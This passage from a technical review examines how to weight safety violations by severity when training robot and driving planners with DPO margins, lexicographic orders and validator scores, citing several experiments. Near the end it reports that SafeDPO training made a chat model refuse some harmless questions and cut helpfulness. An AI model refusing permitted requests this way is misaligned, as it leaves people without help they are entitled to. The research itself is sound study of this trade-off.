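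The step function stops small faults from accumulating, so fifty detours count as one violation of the efficiency rule, just as one detour does. A developer can turn the reward into a penalty by subtracting it from the highest possible reward. SafeGen-LLM sorts VAL's output into five classes, which could also serve as tiers. SLoSa, a training method for task planners, uses reward tiers.

The formula is less reliable when two trajectories break the same rules, because it then compares their average margins over all the rules. A harder collision can therefore rank above a gentler one if the robot does better on comfort. A developer who needs to distinguish a bump from a crash needs a separate severity score inside the collision tier. The weights also grow quickly. With ten rules, the top rule has a weight of about 1,076 and the bottom rule has a weight of 2.01. This is harmless when the score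 only ranks plans, but it matters if training uses the size of the difference between scores.

### Penalties from distance

A collision check that returns only "hit" or "clear" gives the same score to a robot that passes a door frame with 1 mm to spare and one that passes with 5 cm. Peng and colleagues use a penalty that begins to rise before contact:

$$\phi(d) = w_{\text{coll}}\,\mathbb{1}[d<0] + w_{\text{rep}}\,\max(d_{\text{safe}} - d,\,0)^2$$

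Here, $d$ is the distance from the robot's outline to the nearest obstacle point its laser scanner has detected, and it is negative if that point lies inside the outline. The first term is a fixed penalty for a collision. The second is zero until the robot comes closer than a chosen safety margin, $d_{\text{safe}}$, and then grows with the square of the shortfall, $d_{\text{safe}} - d$. The controller also adds a very large penalty to any candidate path that enters the margin.

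With an illustrative margin of 5 cm and $w_{\text{rep}} = 400$, the penalties are:

| Distance to the frame | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0 |
| 2 cm | 0.36 |
| 0 cm (touching) | 1.00 |
| −1 cm (overlapping) | 1.44 plus the collision charge |

In plan A the robot has exactly 5 cm of clearance on each side if it stays in the middle, so its penalty is zero. With a margin of 10 cm, even the best possible route through the opening would get a penalty of 1.00, and a plan that keeps the robot where it is would score better.

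The way the developer combines the values over time also affects the score. The controller adds up the penalty at every tenth of a second. The robot's 0.60 m body takes 6 seconds to pass a thin frame at 0.1 m/s, but 0.75 seconds at 0.8 m/s. With 2 cm of clearance in both cases, the slow pass accumulates eight times the penalty of the fast one, although it is gentler. Scoring each plan by its highest penalty at any moment avoids this.

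The formula leaves out speed. Hitting the frame at 0.8 m/s involves 64 times the kinetic energy of hitting it at 0.1 m/s, but the collision penalty is the same. Depth of overlap is a poor substitute for speed. Peng and colleagues' faster distance calculation covers the robot's outline with rectangles. It always detects an overlap correctly but can misstate the depth where the rectangles overlap one another.

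The penalty is also only as accurate as the robot outline the validator uses. In the tightest of five simulated corridors, a T-shaped robot got through when its controller used the robot's true shape, but failed when the controller simplified the shape by filling in the T's hollows. A validator using the simplified outline would report a collision for a plan that works, and training would then push the model away from that plan.

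### Why confinement raises the stakes

A collision in a tight space often deserves a larger penalty than the same contact in the open, partly because small errors there are more likely to end in contact. Peng and colleagues measure tightness by dividing the robot's width by the width of the passage, which gives 0.83 for plan A. A heading error of 11 degrees would jam this robot in the opening. No heading error would jam it in an opening 0.80 m wide, because it measures only 0.78 m from corner to corner. Low clearance mainly raises the likelihood of contact rather than its severity, but a penalty that a validator computes before the robot moves has to allow for both.

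A violation is more severe when the robot has no escape path. A robot with room to back away can end a contact quickly, while one wedged in a gap may make things worse whichever way it moves. Dead ends also cause failures without any collision. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, ran 180 simulated deliveries with their steering method, and twelve failed. In three of the twelve, the robot entered an area that looked good at the time and then could not climb back onto the pavement to reach its goal. The method's cost functions rated the ground along the robot's immediate path but not whether it could get out again.

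People and structures within the robot's reach add to the harm. A robot that bumps into someone in an open room pushes them away, but if there is a wall behind them, the wall holds them in place while the motors keep pushing. For this reason, ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, sets lower force limits for clamping than for a brief impact. A robot in a narrow aisle may also bring down a loaded shelf.

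The width ratio covers only the first of these dangers. It is 0.83 for an empty doorway and still 0.83 if someone is standing against the frame. To reflect confinement properly, Peng and colleagues' formula would need further terms for whether the robot can reverse out and whether a person stands between it and a fixed surface.

### Settling safety first

A developer can compare plans lexicographically instead of searching for weights. The safer plan ranks higher, and efficiency matters only when two plans are equally safe, so no number of detours can outweigh a collision.

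Taken literally, this rule would rank a plan with one extra millimetre of clearance above a plan that is 8 m shorter, because two plans almost never have exactly the same clearance. Developers therefore need to decide when two plans are safe enough to count as equal. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) sets a threshold of acceptable risk for each high-priority rule and uses the lower-priority rules to choose among the policies that meet it. If no policy can meet a threshold, the method minimises the risk under that rule instead.

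Some violations have no natural order. *PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) gives the example of a car's left and right lane boundaries, neither of which obviously matters more. Its method uses a partial order, which ranks some rules and leaves others unranked. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving. If two actions are incomparable at a higher priority level, a lower-priority objective cannot override that result. For preference training, this suggests leaving out a pair when neither plan is clearly worse.

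Two experiments from 2026 compare a lexicographic order with weighted sums. Jia and How steered robot control models at run time without retraining them. Their method adjusts each proposed path towards the user's preference, cancelling any part of the adjustment that would make the path less feasible. It then filters the candidates by feasibility, then preference, then progress towards the goal. In the main test, a delivery robot had to avoid steps too high for it to climb and, preferably, keep off lawns. Jia and How used seven tuning episodes to choose the best three of 12 weighted-sum settings, then ran every method three times on 60 episodes.

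| Method | Successes out of 60 | Metres driven on lawn | Failures at high steps | Metres driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 44.3 | 9.24 | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| Weighted sums (three settings) | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Lexicographic | 56.0 | 2.60 | 2.0 | 36.9 |

The lexicographic method did better on both objectives, but the robot drove about 9 m further per episode. Jia and How attribute the advantage to differences between episodes. A long route can cross much more lawn than a short one, so a weight that puts feasibility first on one route may fail to do so on another. A penalty that adds up small faults would have the same problem with robot plans of very different lengths.

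The lexicographic method lost its advantage where the costs stayed on a similar scale. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, it succeeded in 81% of attempts and a tuned weighted sum succeeded in 78%, a difference within the variation between runs. On a task in which an arm moved a rod between six obstacles, both methods reached 100%, but the weighted sum did so at only one of the settings tested. The weighted sum succeeded 35% of the time with no weight on feasibility, and 90% of the time with ten or more times the best weight. The lexicographic method also has a constant to set, but it reached 100% at every value tested from 0.1 to 1,000.

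A weighted sum can fail abruptly when one weight changes. In a small two-dimensional test by Jia and How, the paths avoided every wall with a weight of 30 on walls and 3 on lawns. When they raised the lawn weight to 10, 189 of 200 paths went into a wall. Only 5 of the 20 weight combinations they tried avoided all wall collisions.

In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to drive from recorded data in stages, first reducing crashes, then speeding, and only then improving driving performance. For comparison, they trained a model on a weighted sum, with the speeding weight fixed at 1 and the crash weight set to 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000. None of these settings produced a satisfactory driver, and raising the crash weight did not reliably reduce crashes. The staged method met both safety limits in the same simulated environment.

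This comparison tests more than the order of the objectives. In its last stage, LexiSafe still subtracts weighted safety costs from the reward, but it automatically raises a weight whenever the corresponding cost exceeds its limit. Jia and How's method also recalculates its feasibility weight at every step. Both results therefore support adaptive weights over fixed ones, as well as ranking the objectives strictly instead of summing them. Neither experiment trained a language model on preference pairs.

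For such pairs, the order alone decides which plan is preferred. Weights are needed only if the loss uses the size of the difference, as in PKG-DPO, a variant of DPO with a severity term.

### Where the weights come from

Most published penalty weights are set by judgement or tuning. Peng and colleagues say only that their collision weight is large. LexiSafe's comparison used values spanning a 500-fold range. The weights in Veer and colleagues' formula follow from the order of the rules, which people choose.

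*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, fits the order of its rule groups to human preferences. Its algorithm starts with an expert-written order and measures how often that order agrees with people's choices between trajectories. It then tries swapping each pair of rule groups, keeps the swap that improves agreement most, and repeats. The final order matched people's choices significantly better than the experts' order did. But it reflects which trajectory people prefer, and they may misjudge how badly each would injure someone.

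None of these works bases its weights on a recognised scale of injury or hazard. One such scale is the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which trauma researchers use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). It could justify the order of the penalty tiers but not the distances between them, because its grades are only ranks. A grade 4 injury is worse than a grade 2 injury, but not necessarily twice as bad. Developers would still have to choose those distances, so if a planner's penalty for a collision is 40 times its penalty for a detour, that ratio reflects the developer's priorities rather than measured harm.

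### From scores to pairs

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, developed an early way to build preference pairs from a validator's results. They worked with driving instructions and Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters:

1. The model writes several answers to a request such as "turn right at the traffic light".
2. The model rewrites each answer using a fixed vocabulary of observations and actions, such as "car from left" and "stop".
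3. A program turns the answer into a finite-state controller, which lists what the car does in each situation.
4. A model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of the road, tests the controller against 15 traffic rules.
5. For every two answers to the same request, the one that satisfies more rules becomes the preferred answer.

The check can reveal faults that are easy to overlook. One answer had the robot car wait for a green light, look left for traffic, check for pedestrians and then turn right. The model checker found that the light could turn red and another car could arrive from the left during the pedestrian check, in which case the controller would turn the robot car into the other car's path.

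After DPO on about 3,000 pairs, the model's answers satisfied over 90% of the rules, up from 60%. The number of satisfied rules also rose on tasks outside the training data. Yang, Hong and colleagues later compared the same ranking method with LAD-VF, which rewrites the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Plans from the model trained on ranked plans satisfied 97.8% of the rules on the test tasks, compared with 86.0% for rewriting the prompt, or 95.0% when the prompt also included worked examples.

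Like LAD-VF's score, the count does not reflect severity, so an answer that breaks only the rule against turning into a pedestrian scores better than one that breaks two less serious rules. The count can also reward doing nothing. A car that never moves satisfies all five example rules from Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, since each either forbids a movement or requires a stop. A training score needs a penalty for failing to complete the task, smaller than the penalties for serious harm.

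Sampling $m$ plans for a task gives up to $m(m-1)/2$ training pairs. The three doorway plans give three pairs: A over B, with a penalty difference of 0.2; A over C, with a difference of 8; and B over C, with a difference of 7.8. Eight plans would give up to 28 pairs.

Severe faults may be too rare to appear in many pairs. If 1% of a model's plans end in a collision, only about 8% of tasks will have one among eight samples. A developer can collect more examples by choosing harder scenes, such as narrower doorways, or by damaging good plans, for instance by turning plan A's approach by 20 degrees. Damaged plans are easy to make, but if the model would never have written them, learning to reject them may do little to improve its own plans.

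Many plans will tie, especially if the validator only counts broken rules. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues prefer neither of two answers that satisfy the same number of rules. Picking one at random would train the model on noise, so the simplest remedy is to drop the pair. The same remedy applies to pairs whose scores differ by less than the validator's error. If the validator measures clearance to within 1 cm, a 3 mm advantage is no reason to prefer a plan. Jia and How use such tolerances when they filter candidates, so that small differences in noisy costs do not decide the outcome.

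**Pairs in which both plans are unsafe.** Suppose plan D also enters the opening turned by 20 degrees, but at 0.1 m/s. It hits the frame and gets a penalty of 1, while plan C gets 8. Marking D as preferred correctly teaches the model that a slow collision is better than a fast one. But DPO may also make the model more likely to produce plan D than it was before, even though D still hits the frame.

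At run time, choosing the less harmful option makes sense because a robot that is already moving has to do something. Jia and How's filter compares each candidate with the best one available, so at least one always remains, even if all of them are bad. When building a training set, the developer doesn't have to accept a bad plan and can require every preferred plan to pass an absolute safety check. If no sampled plan for a scene passes, the developer can add one that stops and reports that the opening is too narrow, and mark it as preferred over both C and D. The developer could also discard such scenes, but that would remove the cases that are hardest for the model.

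**Near misses.** A plan that clears the frame by 1 cm doesn't collide, but the distance penalty above gives it a score of 0.64, so it can become the rejected plan in a pair with A. Such pairs teach the model to leave room for error.

Pairs of plans just either side of the boundary between fitting and hitting are more informative but less reliable. Turned by 10 degrees, the robot is 59.7 cm wide and fits with about 3 mm to spare. At 11 degrees it is 60.5 cm wide and hits the frame. The plans are nearly identical, so the pair isolates the fault. But if the measured width of the opening is off by 1 cm, either both plans fit or both hit. The collision charge makes the penalty difference large even though the validator's result is least reliable here, so a loss that weights pairs by that difference would give these doubtful labels extra weight.

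## Scaling the preference margin by the penalty

In the margin loss that Amini and colleagues proposed, each pair contributes

$$L = -\log \sigma(h - m)$$

where $h$ is the implicit reward gap and $m$ is the margin, which they call an offset. With $m = 0$ this is ordinary DPO. They set the margin to a constant times an increasing function of the difference between the two answers' scores. A penalty is a score with its sign reversed, so the simplest version for robot plans is

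$$m = \alpha\,(P_l - P_w)$$

Here $P_l$ and $P_w$ are the penalties of the rejected and the preferred plan, and the developer chooses the constant $\alpha$.

The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to a noisy contest in which each plan's total is its implicit reward plus a random amount from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), and the plan with the higher total wins. The difference between the two random amounts follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the sigmoid, so the preferred plan wins with probability $\sigma(h)$. Amini and colleagues require it to win by more than the margin $m$, which has probability $\sigma(h-m)$. Their loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

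If training has widened a pair's gap to 4, the preferred plan wins 98.2% of the time and plain DPO's loss is 0.018. With a margin of 4, the preferred plan wins by at least that margin only half the time, so the loss is 0.69, the same as plain DPO's loss on a pair before training.

### Severity mainly changes when training lets up

In the doorway example, plan A passes cleanly, plan B makes a detour and gets a penalty of 0.2, and plan C hits the frame and gets a penalty of 8. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the margin is 0.1 for A over B and 4 for A over C.

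The effect on training comes from the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update. Differentiating the loss gives the update for one pair, apart from the learning rate:

$$\sigma(m-h)\,\nabla_\theta h$$

The term $\nabla_\theta h$, which is proportional to $\beta$, gives the direction that favours the preferred plan over the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(m-h)$ weights the pair and shrinks as the gap $h$ grows.

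| Gap $h$ | Weight in plain DPO | A over B (margin 0.1) | A over C (margin 4) | Collision weight ÷ detour weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.982 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.881 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 25 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.119 | 44 |

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives a starting weight of one half for every pair in plain DPO. The weight can never exceed 1, so a margin can at most double it at the start. The margin mainly changes how long a pair keeps a large weight. At a gap of 2, the detour pair has little weight left, while the collision pair still has almost all of its initial weight.

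This matters when severe faults are rare. In the earlier mix of 900 detour pairs and 100 collision pairs, if all the gaps widen at the same rate, the collision pairs supply 17% of the total weight at the start, 43% when the gaps reach 2, and 74% when they reach 4. In plain DPO they would supply 10% throughout. A developer who stops training while the gaps are still small will therefore get little benefit from the margins.

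### How large a margin should be

With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 4 requires the log-probability difference between plans A and C to shift by 40 nats. Each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so the odds of A against C must rise by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

If the two plans differ throughout, the 40 nats are spread over many tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes). Across 200 tokens, that is 0.2 nats per token, or a change of about 22% in each token's relative probability. But plans A and C may differ only in an angle and a speed. If only four tokens differ, each has to shift by an average of 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000. The model may then almost never choose a 20-degree turn, even in scenes where that turn is correct.

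The same margin also requires a different shift at each value of $\beta$. A margin of 4 corresponds to 8 nats at $\beta = 0.5$ and 400 nats at $\beta = 0.01$. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026), a study of safety training for chat models, found that the quality of Llama 3.1's answers collapsed under plain DPO at $\beta = 0.01$. Raising $\beta$ reduces the required shift, but *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. A developer who changes $\beta$ therefore has to retune both the margin constant and the learning rate.

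Amini and colleagues measured how far GPT-2 Large drifted from its starting point when they trained it to write positive film reviews. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and the highest values produced the most positive reviews but also the most drift. Drift also depended on the function applied to the score difference. The model reached a sentiment score of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4 from the original model when the margin used the logarithm of the difference, but at a divergence of about 1 when it used the raw difference. Rewards in this task ran from 0 to 2, so neither of these margins could exceed 2. A third version, the difference between the logarithms of the two rewards, can exceed 4 when the worse review's reward is close to zero, and its results lay between the other two. The experiments therefore give little evidence about the effect of a steady margin of 4.

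Penalties can produce much larger margins than that. If a developer gave the collision a penalty of 800, the margin would be half the difference, or 400.

| Rule for the margin | Penalty difference 0.2 | Difference 8 | Difference 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the difference | 0.1 | 4 | 400 |
| Half the difference, capped at 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Logarithm of the difference | −1.61 | 2.08 | 6.68 |
| Logarithm of (1 + difference) | 0.18 | 2.20 | 6.69 |

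With a margin of 400, the gradient weight would stay close to 1 for the whole run, because no realistic amount of training would shift the model by 4,000 nats. The gradient would not explode, since the weight stays below 1. But if the validator reported that collision by mistake, the example would keep training the model in the wrong direction at nearly full weight until the end. A cap limits the damage but treats all faults above it alike. A logarithm compresses the differences between faults while keeping them in order of severity.

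Amini and colleagues' plain logarithm gives a negative margin when the penalty difference $d$ is below 1. The weight at the start of training is then $d/(1+d)$, which is 0.17 for the detour pair and 0.89 for the collision pair. The collision pair's starting weight is therefore 5.3 times the detour pair's, compared with 1.9 times under the linear rule. Almost all of this increase comes from lowering the detour pair's weight, so a developer who uses the plain logarithm accepts slower learning about efficiency.

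Other researchers limit the margin for related reasons. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) clips its margins to a fixed range because, without a limit, the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode. Those margins come from the model being trained and change as it learns, so a validator's fixed margins should be more stable. *ξ-DPO* (2026) uses a bounded target and gives a pair almost no gradient once the pair's gap exceeds that target.

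The margin loss has no such stopping point, so its gaps can keep growing, as they do in plain DPO. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of vision-language models, plain DPO reached a gap of about 27. Developers who use margins still need to limit training length or measure drift directly.

### Both plans can become less likely

The gap reaches 4 whether training raises plan A's log-probability by 20 and lowers plan C's by 20, or lowers A's by 10 and C's by 50. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero.

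A large margin has to come mostly from making the rejected plan less likely. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so if plan A starts at −15, raising it can contribute at most 15 of the 40 nats. The other 25 or more have to come from lowering the log-probability of C. Training is meant to make C less likely, but A and C share most of their text, so an update that lowers the probability of C's wording can lower A's too.

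*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies that link displacement to pairs of similar answers, though the studies measure similarity in different ways. This is a problem for training planners, because the nearly identical pairs that best isolate a fault may also be the most likely to lower the probability of the good plan.

A safety margin does not prevent preferred answers from becoming less likely during training. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Gemma 2, the preferred answers became markedly less likely under both plain DPO and SafeDPO, which subtracts a fixed margin when only one answer is safe. The effect was milder in *ACPO*, where the preferred answer's implicit reward rose early in training and then declined to about +2, while the rejected answer's fell to −25. Implicit reward starts at zero, so the preferred answer was still more likely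 than before training.

Any probability that A and C lose must go to other plans, some of which may be unsafe. Suppose plan E clips the opposite side of the frame but was not among the plans the developer sampled. E is in no pair, so the loss contains no term for it, however large the margin on C. The model may generalise from C and make E less likely too, but it may also produce E more often as C becomes less likely. The developer could detect this by sampling new plans from the partly trained model and running the validator again.

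Several changes to the loss protect the preferred answer directly. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) describes two of them. DPO-Positive adds a term that penalizes drops in the preferred answer's likelihood, and DPO+NLL adds an ordinary training term that raises it. In the paper's tests on Llama 3 8B, both did worse than its own method, MixDPO, which keeps difficult pairs instead of filtering them out. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces the rejected answer's contribution, leaving more of the training signal for the preferred one. For robot plans, the simplest precaution is to record the log-probability of the safe plans during training, because the gap and the loss can both improve while those plans become less likely.

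### When the reference model favours the wrong plan

Even a wide gap does not guarantee that the trained model is more likely to produce the safer plan, because the reference model may have been far more likely to produce the riskier one.

Suppose the reference model gives the colliding plan C a log-probability 30 nats higher than plan A's. If training shifts the difference 20 nats towards A, the implicit reward gap is 2 at $\beta = 0.1$. Plain DPO's loss for the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.13 and the pair's gradient weight falls to 0.12, although C is still 10 nats ahead, or about 22,000 times as likely as A.

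In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a solution undesirable if the model has improved on the reference but still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. They show that such solutions exist whenever the reference favours the rejected answer strongly enough to outweigh the reward difference divided by $\beta$. In that case, reinforcement learning with the same pull towards the reference would also settle on a model that favours the rejected answer. DPO instead keeps pushing the model towards the preferred answer, but the weight on that push fades before the model comes to favour it.

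They found that 45.5% of the pairs in a chat dataset met this condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. This figure counts pairs at risk before training, and the trained model may still rank many of them correctly. The figure also depends on the scale of the rewards. The reward differences in that dataset were worth only 0.2 nats on average, while the reference model's preferences had a standard deviation of about 47 nats. In the doorway example, the penalty difference of 8 is worth 80 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, enough to outweigh the reference model's preference of 30 nats, but the detour's difference of 0.2 is worth only 2 nats.

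A large enough severity margin helps here. The model reaches equal odds between A and C at a gap of 3, where the pair's weight is 0.05 in plain DPO but 0.73 with a margin of 4. With the margin, training therefore still pushes the model strongly past equal odds. The detour pair's margin is only 0.1, which would give almost no help if the reference had the same bias towards B.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also use a margin for this purpose, but base it on the reference model's probabilities instead of severity. To test it, they first trained Llama 3 on rejected answers to worsen its preferences, then trained it on the remaining data with either their method or DPO. When they used 20% of the data for the first step, their method's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, was 27.6%, compared with 17.2% for DPO. When they used 40%, the rates were 24.3% and 16.0%.

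Their formula adds the reciprocals of the two answers' probabilities and multiplies the sum by a constant, 0.25 in the main experiments. The probabilities need rescaling before the formula is applied to whole plans, because a plan might have a log-probability of −30, which would give a margin in the trillions. A simpler correction treats the reference model as neutral wherever it favours the rejected answer. In their test, this correction scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for the full method.

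### A case for the opposite weighting

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, argues for giving less weight to pairs in which one answer is much better than the other. The method trains a reward model on the preference data to estimate this gap, then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that strengthens close comparisons and weakens obvious ones. Rho reasons that a model learns obvious preferences easily and then becomes overconfident about them, while subtle preferences carry more information.

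Applying this method directly to penalties would reverse the severity margin. In one test, Rho counts a difference of 7 or more as obvious and lets the target gap for close comparisons grow up to fourfold. If a developer used the doorway penalties unchanged in that setting, the method would weaken the collision pair and strengthen the detour pair.

Rho tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B to summarise Reddit posts and having a language model judge the results on 1,000 held-out examples. The method's net win rate (wins minus losses) against plain DPO was between 31% and 35%. A further comparison measured each version against the untrained model to separate the effects of the method's two halves.

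| Training method | Net win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 42–45% |
| Weakening obvious pairs only | 48–52% |
| Strengthening close pairs only | 80–83% |

Most of the gain therefore came from strengthening close comparisons, and weakening the obvious ones added little. The full method did beat the strengthening-only version by a net 5.2% when the model always chose its most likely next token, so the experiment is only weak evidence against emphasising severe faults.

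Rho's gap estimates how clearly people prefer one summary, while a penalty measures harm. A bad summary does about the same harm whether or not the mistake was obvious. With robot plans, the harm need not match how easily the model can tell the plans apart. The difference between turning the doorway robot by 10 degrees and by 11 is subtle but has a severe consequence, while an 8 m detour is obvious and nearly harmless. A developer could combine the two approaches by setting the margin from the penalty and giving extra weight to pairs that the model still gets wrong.

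Strengthening close comparisons is also risky when the validator's scores are noisy. Rho warns that a high setting can make the model overfit to noise in these pairs.

### Learning how strong each preference is

A severity margin requires someone to decide how many times worse a collision is than a detour. Chittepu and colleagues avoid that decision by asking an annotator to compare two preferences. In the doorway example, the annotator would judge whether A's advantage over C is greater than A's advantage over B. This judgment orders the two advantages without giving their ratio, so the method suits faults that a developer can rank by severity but can't assign numbers to.

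Training then uses the model's gap for the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. If the current gap for A over B is 1.5, the margin for A over C is also 1.5. The method treats this margin as fixed during the update, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by weakening its preference for A over B.

The same study has the closest available comparison of zero, constant and score-based margins. It used Llama 3.2 3B and UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat answers that language models scored numerically. Another reward model judged the answers. The safety score measures how well the trained model distinguishes better from worse answers on the safety part of RewardBench, a separate benchmark.

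| Margin | Win rate against plain DPO, full dataset | Win rate, 5,000 pairs | Safety score, full dataset | Safety score, 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | – | – | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| Constant, 1 | 54.9% | 53.1% | 71.2 | 63.7 |
| Difference in scores | 61.3% | 56.9% | 75.7 | 63.7 |
| Learned from compared preferences | 62.4% | 62.2% | 81.9 | 62.5 |

Score-based margins beat the constant margin in both settings. Multiplying the loss by the score difference, instead of subtracting it inside the sigmoid, beat plain DPO in only 53.7% and 50.7% of comparisons. The gain in safety scores on the full dataset disappeared with 5,000 pairs. In the smaller test, GPT-4.1 supplied the preference comparisons and agreed with the order implied by the dataset's scores 75.4% of the time.

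The comparison does not show why score-based margins did better. The constant of 1 may have been smaller than the average score-based margin, so part of the gain could come from having larger margins overall. A stricter test would set the constant to that average and include a version that shuffles the score-based margins among the pairs. If the shuffled version did as well as the unshuffled one, the gain would not come from matching each margin to its pair.

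How the researchers paired preferences also had a large effect. The results above come from random pairing. A second version, which compared every preference with an equal number of weaker ones, reached 80% accuracy on held-out pairs, against 71% for plain DPO, but its answers won only 57.8% of comparisons. It had become better at recognising slight preferences and worse at recognising strong ones. A robot planner with the same change would spot more detours but miss more collisions, so its accuracy over all pairs could rise while its accuracy on the severe ones fell.

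A margin can also come from a separate objective. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) takes the margin from a reward model trained on harmlessness preferences, while the main pairs reflect a different preference. The results changed little when that model was built differently or when the margin came from a different dataset.

### No direct test on robot plans

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a robot planner with a DPO margin scaled by a validator's penalty, or to have compared zero, constant and severity-scaled margins on robot plans. The case for the method rests on the mathematics and on experiments with reviews, summaries and chat.

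Several related projects use some of the parts:

- *SafeBranch* (2026) trains household agents on pairs of safe and unsafe actions, using the standard DPO loss without a margin.
- Safe-Align, from *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025), subtracts a margin, but the margin is the same for every pair. It also gives less weight to the actions that the two plans share, so that training concentrates on the point where they diverge.
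- *DriveDPO* (2025) scores a set of candidate driving paths and pairs the best with the worst. The scores then play no further part in the loss.
- *RefineDrive* (2026) does grade the severity of driving failures, but it uses the grades as rewards in GRPO.

The nearest attempt is Pi-GRPO, a system for vehicle and vessel trajectories described by Sharma, in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Trajectory Generation and Reasoning*. Its validator adds up how far a trajectory exceeds limits on speed, acceleration and curvature. One of its three training methods puts that total, $\Phi$, inside the DPO loss:

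$$L = -\log \sigma\big(h - \gamma\,[\Phi(y_w) - \Phi(y_l)]\big)$$

The sign is the opposite of a severity margin's, so the loss gives little weight to pairs in which the preferred plan is much safer. Suppose the clean plan A is preferred to C, $\Phi$ is 0 for A and 8 for C, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The expression inside the sigmoid is then $h + 4$, so the pair starts with a weight of 0.018 instead of 0.982.

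The error matters even more when a label is wrong. If a reviewer had preferred plan C, the weight would be 0.982, and training would push strongly towards the collision. Sharma writes that the term should instead shrink the update in such cases and may even reverse the preference. The printed loss can't reverse it, because its gradient always favours the plan labelled as preferred. Changing the minus sign before $\gamma$ to a plus would give Amini and colleagues' loss, and the mislabelled pair would then have a starting weight of only 0.018.

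Sharma reports a test in which the preferred answers were deliberately infeasible. Plain DPO produced violations in 18% of cases, and adding the physics term with $\gamma = 0.05$ reduced that to zero. Under the printed formula, the term should have increased violations, so the software may use a different sign. The manuscript's main comparison of training methods contains target values for a future run, and its built-in evaluation has only two synthetic trajectories, one with no violations and one that exceeds the speed limit.

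## Other training objectives that weight severe violations

Besides using a margin, researchers have included severity in the labels, a separate loss term, the constant $\beta$ and the reward for reinforcement learning. These choices change the gradient in different ways, and sometimes the gradient doesn't depend on severity at all.

### Reversing unsafe preferences

The method that Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, propose for chat models starts from a strict requirement: the model should be as helpful as possible but never give an unsafe answer. They assign every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity. In DPO's formula for the best model, the exponential of minus infinity is zero, so that model never produces an unsafe answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a safe answer then beats an unsafe one with certainty, whatever the annotators preferred. SafeDPO edits the training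 pairs to match:

- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, the two swap places.
- If both answers are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

The loss then subtracts a fixed margin $m$ from the implicit reward gap $h$ when only the rejected answer is unsafe:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(h - m\,(u_l - u_w)\big)$$

Here $u$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. A swap reverses the direction of a pair's update, while the margin only raises the pair's weight.

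If people label robot plans, some will prefer a fast plan that scrapes a door frame to a slow one that doesn't. Swapping the labels so that the safe plan is preferred corrects this, but the swap would do nothing for labels from a validator that ranks safety first, since they already favor the safe plan. A binary safety label also doesn't record how severe a violation is, and dropping pairs in which both plans are unsafe discards the comparison between a slow collision and a fast one.

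Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs of chat answers. When they used a margin of 10 in training, an automatic safety model rated 97.2% of the trained model's answers as safe. They also added the margin to ordinary DPO, using three ways of choosing the pairs.

| Pairs used for DPO | Safe answers, no margin | Safe answers, margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| More helpful answer preferred | 38.6% | 51.6% |
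| Same, without pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe | 50.5% | 62.1% |
| Safer answer preferred | 76.8% | 93.9% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a margin is not enough without the edited pairs. The last row is the most relevant to robot plans, because a validator also ranks the safer option higher. In that row, the margin added 17 points and raised the helpfulness score from 1.0 to 3.4, on a scale where the starting model scores 0 and DPO on helpfulness alone scores 10. This supports using a margin for safety, but the margin was the same size for every unsafe answer, however severe.

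SafeDPO also made the model more cautious. Human raters judged 94% of its answers safe, up from 43% before preference training, but the share they found helpful fell from 87% to 50%. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, the model fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless ones. The rate was 4% or less for each of the six other methods.

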